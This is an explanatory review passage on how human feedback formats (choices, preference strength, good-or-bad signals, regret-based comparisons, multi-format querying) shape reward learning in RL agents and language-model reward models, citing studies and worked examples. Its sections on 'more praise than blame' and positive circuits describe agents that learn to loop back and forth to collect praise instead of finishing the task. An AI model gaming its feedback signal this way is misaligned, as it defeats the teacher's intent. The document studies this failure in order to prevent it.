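They also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution isn't logistic. This is a poor test, because the model describes how often people choose each answer in a given pair and doesn't restrict how the gaps are spread across different pairs.

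In their best experiment, each labeller compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so she could judge each pair of answers and then say which model she preferred overall. Training on prices favoured a model she liked at least as well as the other in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where prices were right 92% of the time and choices 33%. Knowing the strength of her preferences therefore seldom changed the decision, but usually improved it when it did. However, the labeller had just named the prices, so she may have reached her overall preference by adding them up.

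In full training of a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% with prices, 51.1% with choices). When the researchers weighted each case by its price, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. Training on prices did better where one answer was better in substance and worse where the answers differed only in style. On Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, the model trained on prices won 5.9% of contests against GPT-4, up from 3.8%.

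These results favour prices, but the two methods also use different loss functions. Setting all the prices to the same size and then training with the squared error would have shown how much of the gain came from the prices themselves.

### Ratings, comparisons and margins for the same answers

Developers were already using coarser measures of preference strength. For its Llama 2 models in 2023, Meta added a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the reward model has to score two answers further apart when a person's preference is stronger. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested this margin and compared ratings with pairwise preferences on the same answers. Annotators rated each answer on a five-level scale, then said which of two answers was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

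If Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's and m is the strength, from 1 to 3, the two losses that use strength are

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The scaled loss, which the researchers introduced, treats a "much better" like three ordinary answers.

The methods can give different results for the example at the start of this section. Suppose the teacher calls A "slightly better" (1) when B looks worthless, and B "much better" (3) when B looks worth 10. For the squared error, she gives the exact gaps, 1 and 9.

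| What the program fits | Result |
|---|---|
| Choices only | A ahead by 0.41 |
| Choices with a margin | A ahead by 0.40 |
| Choices scaled by strength | B ahead by 0.69 |
| Stated gaps, squared error | B ahead by 3 |

The margin barely helps because one answer can have only a limited effect on the scores, and an answer that contradicts the current scores already has almost the maximum effect.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the order of the methods was similar:

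| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, choices only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then scaled comparisons | 93.7 |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format of the feedback matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. But RewardBench only tests whether a model puts responses in the right order, so a model could score 100 while getting the size of every gap between them wrong. The improvement from scaling must therefore come from learning the order better, perhaps because clear preferences are more reliable. RewardBench doesn't measure whether the model would make better trade-offs.

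Preference strength made little difference when the researchers trained chatbots directly with DPO. The plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points. A chatbot trained with their best reward model and a different algorithm, REINFORCE, scored 85.0.

Annotators also disagreed about how much better one option was, with agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread answers or no clear overall winner. This filtering makes the training data cleaner, but the higher figure is weak evidence of how reliably one person judges strength of preference.

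Margins, which tell the agent how much better one option is than another, look more useful in a small test from Delft University of Technology. In *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Makarov, Cavalcante Siebert and Mone used a simulated teacher to train agents on control tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, with five runs per condition. Adding a margin to comparisons improved performance and made results more consistent across runs. Exact scores worked well even with few questions, while noisy scores needed 100 or 200. The simulated teacher took its margins from the true rewards, though, so the test shows how much margins help when the teacher judges them without error.

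### When order is enough

A ranking is enough when the agent can pick the best option separately in each case. A program that drafts ten replies to one question and sends the best doesn't need to know how much better it is than the others. The same is true of a robot whose actions have predictable results, if the teacher compares whole attempts from the same starting point.

A ranking is also enough when the teacher compares whole policies, because she then weighs the good and bad outcomes herself. For example, she could watch twenty attempts by each of two robot arms and pick the better one. But comparing policies takes time, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to choose between two chatbots.

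The strength of a preference matters when one policy has to serve many cases and improving some makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum saw this in a DPO run, where 27% of the 100 test examples they followed ended with a higher loss than they started with. Strength matters most when a rare case has very high stakes, as with the medical error.

A coarse measure may often be enough. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) recommends labels such as "strong" and "weak", which are easier for people to give than numbers and already exist in many datasets. But coarse labels limit how much a large difference can count. If option B is worth 100 in one case in ten and nothing otherwise, it averages 10, against 1 for A. Even if the teacher says "much better" every time B succeeds, the scaled loss counts 0.3 for B and 0.9 for A, so the agent learns to choose A.

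## What a person's signal stands for

Suppose a robot arm moves its gripper over a button, and the teacher signals "good". She may mean that the step deserves a reward, that it was the right thing to do, that it was better than what the arm usually does, or that the arm is now likely to succeed. The agent receives +1 in every case, so the algorithm's designer has to decide what the +1 means. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent can learn bad behaviour even when all the teacher's feedback is sensible.

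### One "good", four meanings

Suppose the teacher has pressed "good" each time the arm moved over the button and has given no other signal.

If the arm treats the signal as a **reward**, each "good" adds to the total it tries to maximize. It can earn another "good" by moving away from the button and back again, while pressing the button ends the attempt. So the arm learns to go back and forth, much like the arm that hovered to collect its state ratings.

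If the signal is **a label of the right action**, each "good" counts as evidence that moving over the button is right from that position. The policy-shaping algorithm Advise treats feedback this way. The agent gains nothing by going back and forth, because the trainer never labelled moving away as right.

If the signal is **an advantage**, "good" means the move is better than what the arm would otherwise do, so the arm makes it more often. There may still be a better move, and once the arm has learned that one, the old move should be rated "bad".

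**As a long-term value**, "good" means things usually go well after this move. The arm can then also favour earlier moves that lead to it.

The effect of a less enthusiastic answer also depends on which of the four meanings the signal has. Suppose the teacher at first answered the move with four quick presses, but has got used to it and now presses once.

| The agent treats "good" as | Effect of the single press |
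|---|---|
| A reward | Lowers the reward it expects for the move from 4 towards 1 |
| A label of the right action | Adds one more vote for the move |
| An advantage | Makes the move more likely again, by less than before |
| A long-term value | Lowers its estimate from 4 towards 1, perhaps below that of a worse move |

### More praise than blame

People's habit of praising more than they blame makes it risky to treat their signals as rewards. Knox and Stone examined the balance of praise and blame in earlier experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). In one experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 teachers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, when the agents were generally at their worst. In two experiments with TAMER, 45 of 46 teachers gave more praise than blame overall, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't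 clear ten lines in a game.

When a teacher gives a lot of praise, some loop of behaviour will probably earn more praise than blame each time the agent repeats it. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit. Its value to the agent depends on the discount factor γ. If a robot arm earns 0.5 per step on average by fidgeting beside a button it is meant to press, fidgeting for ever is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next signal, as TAMER does, so a single "good", worth 1, for pressing the button outweighs fidgeting. With γ = 0.99, fidgeting is worth 50, and no teacher is likely to give 50 "good" signals for one success.

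To test this, Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to cross a 30-cell maze by pressing a reward key or a punishment key. They randomly assigned each person to one of five discount factors and stopped the training once the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. The table covers four of the five groups. Its last column is based on the significance tests Knox and Stone report.

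| γ | Value of fidgeting for ever | Teachers whose robot reached the goal five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 of 7 |

Of the 42 teachers, 35 gave signals containing a positive circuit that would have trapped an agent with γ = 1. Teachers adapted somewhat. Most of those training agents with γ at 0.99 or above punished more than they rewarded, and one teacher in the 0.9 group complained that the robot responded only to the punishment key.

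A small change largely removed the problem. In a second experiment, with 107 usable teachers, the robot treated reaching the goal as a return to the start instead of the end of an attempt, so success no longer ended the praise. With γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the goal five times.

Knox and Stone also started the 19 successful robots in this group from ten cells away from the best path, and 18 found the goal from every cell. When they blocked the path, 9 of the 19 found a way round, compared with only 1 of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. An agent that adds up future signals can therefore learn where the teacher wants it to go, while one that seeks only immediate approval mostly learns which moves she liked.

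But this success depended on the maze being small enough for the program to recompute the value of every cell about 40 times per step. In a third experiment, some robots used a planner that mostly updated cells near the robot, as a program for a larger task would have to. They took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for robots with full updates. Knox and Stone suspect that general praise made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones.

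### The same step, praised and then punished

TAMER and Advise both assume that a teacher's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the agent currently behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones, and rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

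The researchers had programmed the dog's moves in advance. In its first two walks, the dog crossed the green cells, took a detour around them or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third walk, it took the detour in every group. The table shows how participants rated the first step of that walk.

| Earlier walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Across the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
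| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog behave badly praised the same step that the others punished. If feedback only labelled the right action, it wouldn't depend on what people had seen before. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore propose treating feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour.

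The robot arm shows why the sign can change. Wedging the box against a wall is worth 6. When the arm is a beginner and pushes down one time in ten, the state above the button is worth 0.2, so wedging has an advantage of 5.8. Once the arm pushes down eight times in ten, the state is worth 8.6 and the advantage of wedging is −2.6. The advantage of pushing down also shrinks, from 10.8 for the beginner to 2.4, and then to 0.12 when the arm pushes down 99 times in 100. A teacher who follows the advantage will give less and less feedback as the arm improves.

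The dog experiment only partly fits this account. A dog that had already taken the detour twice was doing what it always did, so its first step had an advantage of zero, yet people rated that step −18.3. They may have been punishing the dog for not improving. The advantage should also have been lowest for the dog that knew the best route, but its average rating was slightly higher than the detour dog's, though not significantly. The paper doesn't state how many people took part. The results are good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's behaviour, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

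The researchers' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the signal *f* to change the policy directly. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, each signal changes them by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

where α is the learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for the fact that common actions attract more signals. If the signals match the advantage on average, COACH provably improves the policy until no small change would help.

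The proof still holds if the teacher adds the same amount to her signal for every action in a state, because the effects of the added amounts cancel out on average. A generally friendly teacher is therefore less of a problem for COACH than for an agent that treats praise as reward. But she has to be equally friendly about every action in a state, and the agent needs enough signals for the effects to cancel out.

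MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also tended to forget earlier lessons. In a test designed to expose this forgetting, the trainer gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still at first, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it once.

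The single press in the first table has this effect. If the model predicts a signal of 4 for staying and 3 for driving, a reward of 1 at a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the prediction for staying to 2.5, below the prediction for driving. COACH would have made staying more likely. However, the only trainer in the robot test was one of the researchers, who deliberately taught in ways that suit COACH, so the test doesn't show how well COACH works with ordinary teachers.

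### What silence means

A teacher who decides when to give signals gives none for most actions. Neither TAMER's original program nor COACH learns from these silences. In the maze experiments, Knox and Stone instead counted silence as a signal of zero, which lowered the predicted score of a move the teacher had praised before.

A teacher's silence can also be evidence of whether a move was right. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, the SABL algorithm by Loftin and others can learn how often a particular teacher gives praise or punishment. Suppose one teacher praises 3 in 10 right moves and punishes 8 in 10 wrong ones. She stays silent after 70% of right moves and 20% of wrong ones, so each silence multiplies the odds that the move was right by 3.5. If another teacher praises 8 in 10 right moves and punishes 3 in 10 wrong ones, each silence divides those odds by 3.5. An agent that mistook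 one teacher for the other would misread most of that teacher's silences.

Earlier studies found that teachers give fewer signals as training goes on. The advantage account predicts this decline, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that the teachers may simply have been tired. Having the teacher judge selected clips avoids much of this ambiguity, because she has to answer or say that she can't tell.

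### Two ways to choose between clips

Comparisons need an interpretation too. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward, a quantity called the *partial return*. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, contrast this with *regret*, which measures how much the agent's decisions cost it compared with the best possible ones:

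$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr]$$

The asterisks mean that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Each term is an advantage with its sign reversed.

For example, two one-second clips of the robot arm might both begin two seconds away from a press, where a perfect arm can expect a return of 10. The arm moves over the button in one clip and stays still in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −1, so a teacher who judges by partial return has no preference. But the arm can still reach a total of 10 after moving over the button, and only 9 after staying still. The regrets are therefore 0 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a teacher who judges by regret will choose the moving clip 73% of the time.

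If the program wrongly assumes partial return, it can explain her choices only by giving extra reward for moving over the button. Earlier work cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that the fitted reward then amounts to the advantage under the best policy, which here is 0 for moving over the button and −2 for moving back. These values are safe because a round trip loses 2 points. But comparisons don't set a zero point for the reward. If the fitted reward is 2 points too high at every step, a round trip gains 2 points and the arm goes back and forth again.

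People seem to judge more by regret than by partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had four control groups choose between short paths on a grid. Three groups judged paths in a delivery-van game and one in a spaceship game. Regret correctly predicted 56% to 73% of choices, depending on the group, and partial return 49% to 60%. Regret was more accurate in every group. This fits the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which people favoured clips that were likely to lead to reward later.

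Luck can also make a correct decision end badly. If the arm pushes down correctly but the box happens to slip off the table, the decision still has zero regret. A teacher who compares what she can expect after the clip with what she could expect before it will prefer a clumsy attempt that happened to work to this one.

These differences mostly disappear when people compare single replies from a language model, because each reply is one decision with nothing after it. They would matter again if people compared stretches of a longer conversation or task.

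### When the teacher is wrong about what comes next

A teacher who considers what would happen after a clip ends relies on her own beliefs, which may be false. If she wrongly thinks there is a second button on the left side of the box, she will prefer clips that end with the gripper on the left. An agent that has an accurate model of the box, and interprets her choices as if she shared it, will infer that she wants the gripper on the left for its own sake.

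Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model that separates her goals from her beliefs. It gives a clip of T steps the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where V is her own estimate, right or wrong, of the return to come after the last state. The program fits both r and V to her choices and then trains the agent on r alone. It can tell the two apart because a state in the middle of a clip contributes only its reward, while the last state contributes her estimate. If she valued the left side for itself, she would also prefer clips that merely pass through it. The model also covers teachers who judge by partial return, since V is then zero everywhere.

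Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward function r expresses the teacher's real goals if her choices follow the model consistently, even when her beliefs are wrong. They also simulated two teachers who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One falsely believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The program recovered nearly the same reward function from both teachers' choices.

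However, with three-step clips that ended in different cells, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Learning slowed further when the researchers multiplied the better-informed teacher's estimates of future return by two, four or eight, probably because these estimates then outweighed the rewards in the clips.

Comparing only clips that end in the same state sped up learning, because the teacher's estimate of that state's value is then the same for both clips and cancels out. Such pairs are easy to find on a grid of 25 cells, but two recordings of a real robot rarely end in exactly the same position. The simulated teachers also followed the model's formula exactly, which people won't do.

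### Changing the answers to suit the algorithm

Designers usually look for an algorithm that fits how people answer, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the answers instead. They first taught participants the rules of the delivery game, in which a van loses points as it drives, gains 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Then they tested three ways of steering people's choices towards partial return or regret.

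One intervention displayed each path's partial return or regret. Calculating these requires a known reward function, so this intervention only shows that people can be steered. Another taught people to work out the quantity and practise choosing by it. The simplest changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

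The table shows the share of choices that matched the intended rule.

| Change | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Control | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
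| Train people, then switch to another game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train people, then switch to another game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The six increases are statistically significant, but the tests treat every answer as independent, even though nine or ten people gave all 430 to 500 answers in the smaller groups. Rewording the question didn't increase agreement with regret, perhaps because people already leaned that way. In a version of the game with random outcomes, agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% after the rewording, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

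Training also has drawbacks. Trained people took about twice as long as untrained people, and after switching games, those who had learned regret found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return. But people agreed more with the regret rule, rating their agreement at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.2 for partial return. Training people to judge by partial return may therefore teach them to answer against their own judgement. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, so an ordinary group of teachers might respond less well.

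In most conditions, when people's answers matched the rule better, the resulting reward function led to near-perfect driving more often. The exception was training for partial return in the original game. There, people followed the rule, but the program still learned poorly, at least partly because too few pairs included a path that reached the destination early. Such pairs help the program set the zero point, and adding 50 simulated comparisons of this kind improved the results.

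### Testing a format with only one interpretation

If an experiment interprets each feedback format in only one way, its results depend on both the format and the interpretation. In the maze, people used the same two keys for the same task, and the robot reached the goal five times for all ten teachers with γ = 0 but for only one in seven with γ = 1. A researcher who had tried only γ = 1 might have concluded that good-or-bad signals can't teach a robot to cross a maze. The FRESH experiment, in which an agent learned little about Bowling from state labels, also treated those labels only as a plain reward.

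A fairer test would try each format with several interpretations and compare the formats using the best interpretation for each. Researchers would also have to report the exact question they asked and how they treated silence, since either can change what an answer means.

Simulated teachers hide the problem. A program that picks the clip with the higher true return answers exactly as a partial-return model assumes, but people who judge by regret don't. Comparisons can therefore do better in simulation than they would with people, even people who make no mistakes. A program that labels actions by a fixed standard also hides the problem, because it never punishes a step it praised earlier.

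## Tests of several formats at once, and why their results disagree

Researchers who compare feedback formats have often designed an algorithm for one of them. A few groups have tested many formats without promoting any, and the best format still varied by task.

### Six kinds of answer from one simulated teacher

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) is the broadest of these tests. It covers ten simulated environments: six in which a body walks, runs, hops or swims, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. The researchers trained expert agents in each environment and recorded copies saved at different stages of training, so the behaviour ranged from clumsy to skilled. They cut the recordings into segments of up to 50 steps. A program with access to the true rewards then generated six kinds of feedback.

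| Format | How the program produced an answer |
|---|---|
| Score | Divided the range of returns into ten equal parts and scored each segment from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Preferred the segment with the higher return, leaving out pairs with nearly equal returns |
| Correction | Let the experts start from the same state as a segment, and kept the best result if it beat the original |
| Demonstration | Used the same expert segments as examples to prefer to random behaviour |
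| Description | Grouped similar states and actions and gave each group its average reward |
| Comparison of descriptions | Stated which of two groups had the higher average reward |

The experiment left out good-or-bad labels, longer rankings and state-value judgements. Each format drew on 10,000 segments or groups. The researchers fitted reward models to scores and descriptions using squared error, and to the other formats using the Bradley-Terry loss. They then trained agents on the predicted rewards without updating the reward models.

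With error-free feedback, agents trained on some formats matched the experts in three environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually worked best, but demonstrations did better in Swimmer. In Swimmer and in Ant, which uses a four-legged robot, agents did much worse than those trained with the true reward.

Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the environments, which the researchers see as a challenge to the belief that comparisons are better. But the feedback came from a program that reads the true reward, so these results can't test the main argument for comparisons, which is about how people answer.

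Descriptions probably also succeeded largely because the teacher was simulated. Each description gave an exact average reward for behaviour at a single step, so 10,000 of them nearly specified the reward function. A score reduced the rewards of up to 50 steps to one of ten levels. To give descriptions like these, a person would have to put an exact number on a set of joint angles and motor forces.

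Comparisons held up relatively well when the researchers reduced the amount of feedback, while scores and descriptions did noticeably worse. The test put descriptions at a disadvantage, because the program kept the small groups it had made for the full dataset. With fewer descriptions to give, it could have used larger groups and still covered all the behaviour.

The researchers then added errors, using one setting to control the noise in all six formats. Noise moved scores up or down, flipped comparisons between segments with similar returns, and distorted the states and actions in demonstrations. Reward models trained on scores and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. The agents often performed surprisingly well despite the noise, and moderate noise even helped some of those trained on corrections. It is less clear which environments noise affects most, because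 the main text describes Cheetah as sensitive to it while the appendix counts it among the more robust cases.

A reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. In Ant, the models' predictions closely followed the true reward, but the agents did poorly. In Humanoid, a simulated human body, agents performed almost as well as the experts even though the predictions followed the true reward less closely. This weakens any comparison of formats that tests only the reward models.

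Combining formats gave mixed results. In early tests on Cheetah, the researchers averaged the predictions of two reward models at a time, and every pair that left out corrections did better than either of its formats alone. In the main experiment, averaging all six models matched the best single format on Cheetah, but on Walker it did no better than the average single format, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain predictions didn't prevent such failures.

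### A robot that chooses how to ask

If the best format varies, a robot could choose a format as it learns. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) developed a method for this in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, and Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) tested it with people in a paper of the same title. Their robot already has a reward function for its task, such as delivering an object, but has to learn which actions cause damage along the way.

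The robot can ask the teacher to approve or reject an action, to say whether a rejected action does mild or severe damage, or to choose the safer of two actions. It can also ask her to correct its action, with or without a note on severity, or to demonstrate a safe one. The program uses every answer to label individual actions as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. A classifier then predicts labels for actions the teacher hasn't judged.

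In each round, the program first decides which states to ask about. It groups similar states and asks more questions about the groups where its earlier predictions were wrong. It then chooses the format *f* with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}$$

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the teacher will answer in format f, C(f) is the effort it takes her, *t* is the round number, and n_f is the number of times the program has received that format. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. V_f is the gap between the teacher's labels and the robot's predictions after it last learned from that format.

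Suppose the robot is in round 10 and has received good-or-bad labels six times and corrections once. The teacher answers 90% of requests for labels, each label takes 1 unit of effort, and V is 0.5, so the first term for labels is 0.9 / (0.5 × 1) = 1.8. She answers 60% of requests for corrections, which take 3 units each, and V is 0.2, so the first term for corrections is 0.6 / (0.2 × 3) = 1. The second terms are 0.62 for labels and 1.52 for corrections. The totals are 2.42 and 2.52, so the robot asks for a correction, mainly because it has received only one so far.

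Anand and colleagues call V_f the information gain and say their rule maximises it, but the formula divides by V_f and so favours formats where it is small. That is reasonable if a small gap means the robot learned the teacher's answers well, but it could also mean that the robot learned nothing new from them. The printed procedure also starts V_f at zero, which would make the first choice impossible to calculate.

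In simulation, Anand and Saisubramanian also tested the formats one at a time. Corrections prevented damage with the fewest answers. Good-or-bad labels took more answers, and adding severity to them made little difference. Choosing the safer action was less effective alone but helped when combined with corrections. Order also mattered, as demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot pushed a box, but after them when it had to avoid breaking vases.

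The weak result for comparisons may come from how the program used them. It labelled the chosen action harmless and the other severely harmful, even if both were safe or both were harmful. Suppose three-quarters of all actions are safe, all damage counts the same, and the program pairs actions at random. Both actions are then safe or both harmful in 62.5% of pairs, and each of these pairs produces one false label. About 31% of all labels would be wrong, even if the teacher made no mistakes.

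In the test with people, 30 participants taught a real robot arm to deliver two objects without hitting obstacles. Each participant tried four versions of the teaching program.

| What the program did | Average penalty for damage | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the states and the format | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Chose the format but asked about random states | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Chose the states but always asked for demonstrations | 10.50 | 2.56 |
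| Used an earlier method that chooses formats by how rational the teacher seems | 5.00 | 2.64 |

Choosing the format helped little unless the program also asked about the right states. The full method's lead over the earlier method is 1.17 points, less than the standard error of the full method's average (1.21). Anand and colleagues report no significance test for the penalties. The full method's workload wasn't significantly lower than any other version's.

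The only fixed format in this test was demonstrations, which participants found the most demanding of the four formats they tried. A robot that asked only for corrections, the best single format in the simulations, would have been a stronger baseline.

### Teaching minigolf with seven controls

Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, let some participants choose the format of their feedback. Thirty-three people with no experience of the robot taught it to play minigolf. In each of 40 rounds, they watched two swings and marked any they liked. Fifteen had only this option. The other eighteen could also mark a swing as an example to follow or avoid, demonstrate one, change the robot's speed, control how much it experimented, or save a swing to return to later.

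The robot holed a median of 26.5 out of 80 shots with the full set of controls and 5 with the basic option, a statistically significant difference. Participants rated their satisfaction with the full set at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the basic option.

This is strong evidence that extra controls can help, but weaker evidence for combining feedback formats. The speed and experimentation sliders changed the learner's settings directly, and the save button protected a good swing from later mistakes. The basic option, which Beierling and colleagues call a preference, was in effect a good-or-bad label for each swing rather than a pure comparison, because a participant could like both swings or neither. The program counted a liked swing as 100 and a disliked one as −100. Marking a swing as an example changed these values to 150 and −150, which gave the second group a finer scale.

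### When changing formats is worth the trouble

The best format in these studies varied with the task and the feedback already collected, and it can also depend on the teacher. Kaufmann and colleagues report that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when a person acts very rationally. A teacher who acts less rationally as she tires might therefore do better to start with demonstrations and switch to comparisons. White and colleagues also propose switching formats, from ratings to comparisons.

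Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which reviews research on robots that work with people. They found no format that researchers preferred everywhere, because needs differ between applications and stages of development.

But acting on this view means the teacher has to learn several ways of answering. Anand and colleagues' participants practised all four formats before the main test and rated how likely they were to answer in each one and how much effort it took. The program treats those ratings as fixed, so it can't adjust if a teacher tires of demonstrations after half an hour. It also uses some of her answers on formats that turn out to be unhelpful.

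Avoiding damage can slow the robot down too. In a simulated navigation test, Anand and colleagues' method completed the task at an average cost of 64.8, compared with 40.1 for the earlier method of choosing formats. Some of that increase was necessary, since a robot that knew all the damage it could cause had a cost of 51.4. Anand and colleagues nevertheless claim in their discussion that their method has lower overall costs than the others.

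Teachers may also ignore some of the available formats. Only two of the eighteen minigolf participants who had all the controls completed a demonstration, although the researchers could teach the task in fewer than 20 movements by combining demonstrations with other controls. Each extra format takes work to build and test, and the program has to convert teachers' answers in that format into a form it can combine with the rest. A poor conversion can turn correct answers into misleading ones, as happened with the false labels from comparisons.

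A project with limited time may only need to try two formats at the start and keep the better one. None of these studies tested whether continuing to switch between formats works better.

### The main results side by side

The table lists tests in which researchers compared different formats or two versions of one format. "Labels" are good-or-bad signals, and the "budget" is whatever the researchers kept equal.

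| Study | Formats | Teacher | Task | Budget | How the agent or model learned | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons, exact scores | Simulated | Robot control, Atari | Answers | Reward model, squared error for scores | Comparisons in control, mixed in Atari |
| White and colleagues | Ratings, comparisons | Simulated | Walker, Quadruped | 1,000 or 2,000 answers | Reward model, separate loss for each format | Ratings, with a suitable number of levels |
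| White and colleagues | Two-level ratings, comparisons | 20 people | Cheetah, Swimmer | 30 minutes | Same as above | About even, ratings slightly ahead on Swimmer |
| Kharyal and colleagues | Ratings, comparisons | Simulated | Six robot tasks | Answers | R4 for ratings, three other methods for comparisons | Ratings |
| Yu and colleagues | Labels, scores | 90 people | Real arm, button | 200 clips | TAMER | Labels slightly ahead of raw scores, filtered scores ahead of labels |
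| Kreutzer and colleagues | Scores, comparisons | 30 people | Translation | 800 translations | Reward model | Scores, narrowly |
| Wilde and colleagues | Slider, choices | 18 and 14 people | Serving a drink | 10 questions | Reward function fitted to answers | Slider for predictions, neither for behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Continuous signal, labels | 50 people | Bowling, two mazes | 10 minutes | GUIDE for the signal, Deep TAMER for labels | Continuous signal in mazes, even in Bowling |
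| Kompatscher and colleagues | Groups, pairs | 10 people | Hopper | 21 minutes | Reward model | Groups in seven of ten sessions |
| Katkuri and colleagues | Pairs, rankings | AI model | Three robot-arm tasks | Four questions a round | Reward model | None consistently |
| Xiao and colleagues | Labels for actions, labels for states | Human | Bowling | Same recordings | Predicted labels added to game reward | Labels for actions |
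| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Ratings, comparisons | Human annotators | Chatbot answers | Same answers | Reward model | Ratings, narrowly once comparisons include strength |
| *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* | Six formats | Simulated | Ten environments | 10,000 segments or groups | Reward model | Usually descriptions |
| Anand and Saisubramanian | Six formats | Simulated | Avoiding damage | Query budget | Classifier trained on labels | Corrections |

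None of these tests had people teach the same agent with all four formats (labels, rankings, scores and state values). State value appears only in Xiao and colleagues' labels for states.

Christiano et al. and Kharyal et al. reached opposite conclusions about scores and comparisons, though both used accurate simulated teachers and simulated robots. The most likely reason is that their algorithms use scores differently. Christiano et al. tried to predict exact totals, whereas Kharyal et al.'s algorithm, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. Scores were also fitted by squared error in the test of six formats, so they might have done better there with R4.

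Other comparisons changed the algorithm along with the format, as the test of GUIDE against Deep TAMER did. In tests by Yu and colleagues, adding a filter alone moved scores from just behind labels to ahead of them. A researcher who spends months improving the algorithm for one format but takes the algorithm for the other from an older paper will tend to find that the first format performs better.

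### Answers or minutes: an invented example

The choice of budget can reverse a result even if nothing else changes. In an invented example, a teacher trains the robot arm with either good-or-bad labels, which take her 4 seconds each, or comparisons, which take 9. After 100 answers, the arm presses the button in 60% of attempts if she gave labels and 70% if she gave comparisons. But she could give 225 labels in the 15 minutes that 100 comparisons take, and the arm would then succeed in 75% of attempts, so labels do better if the budget is her time instead of the number of answers.

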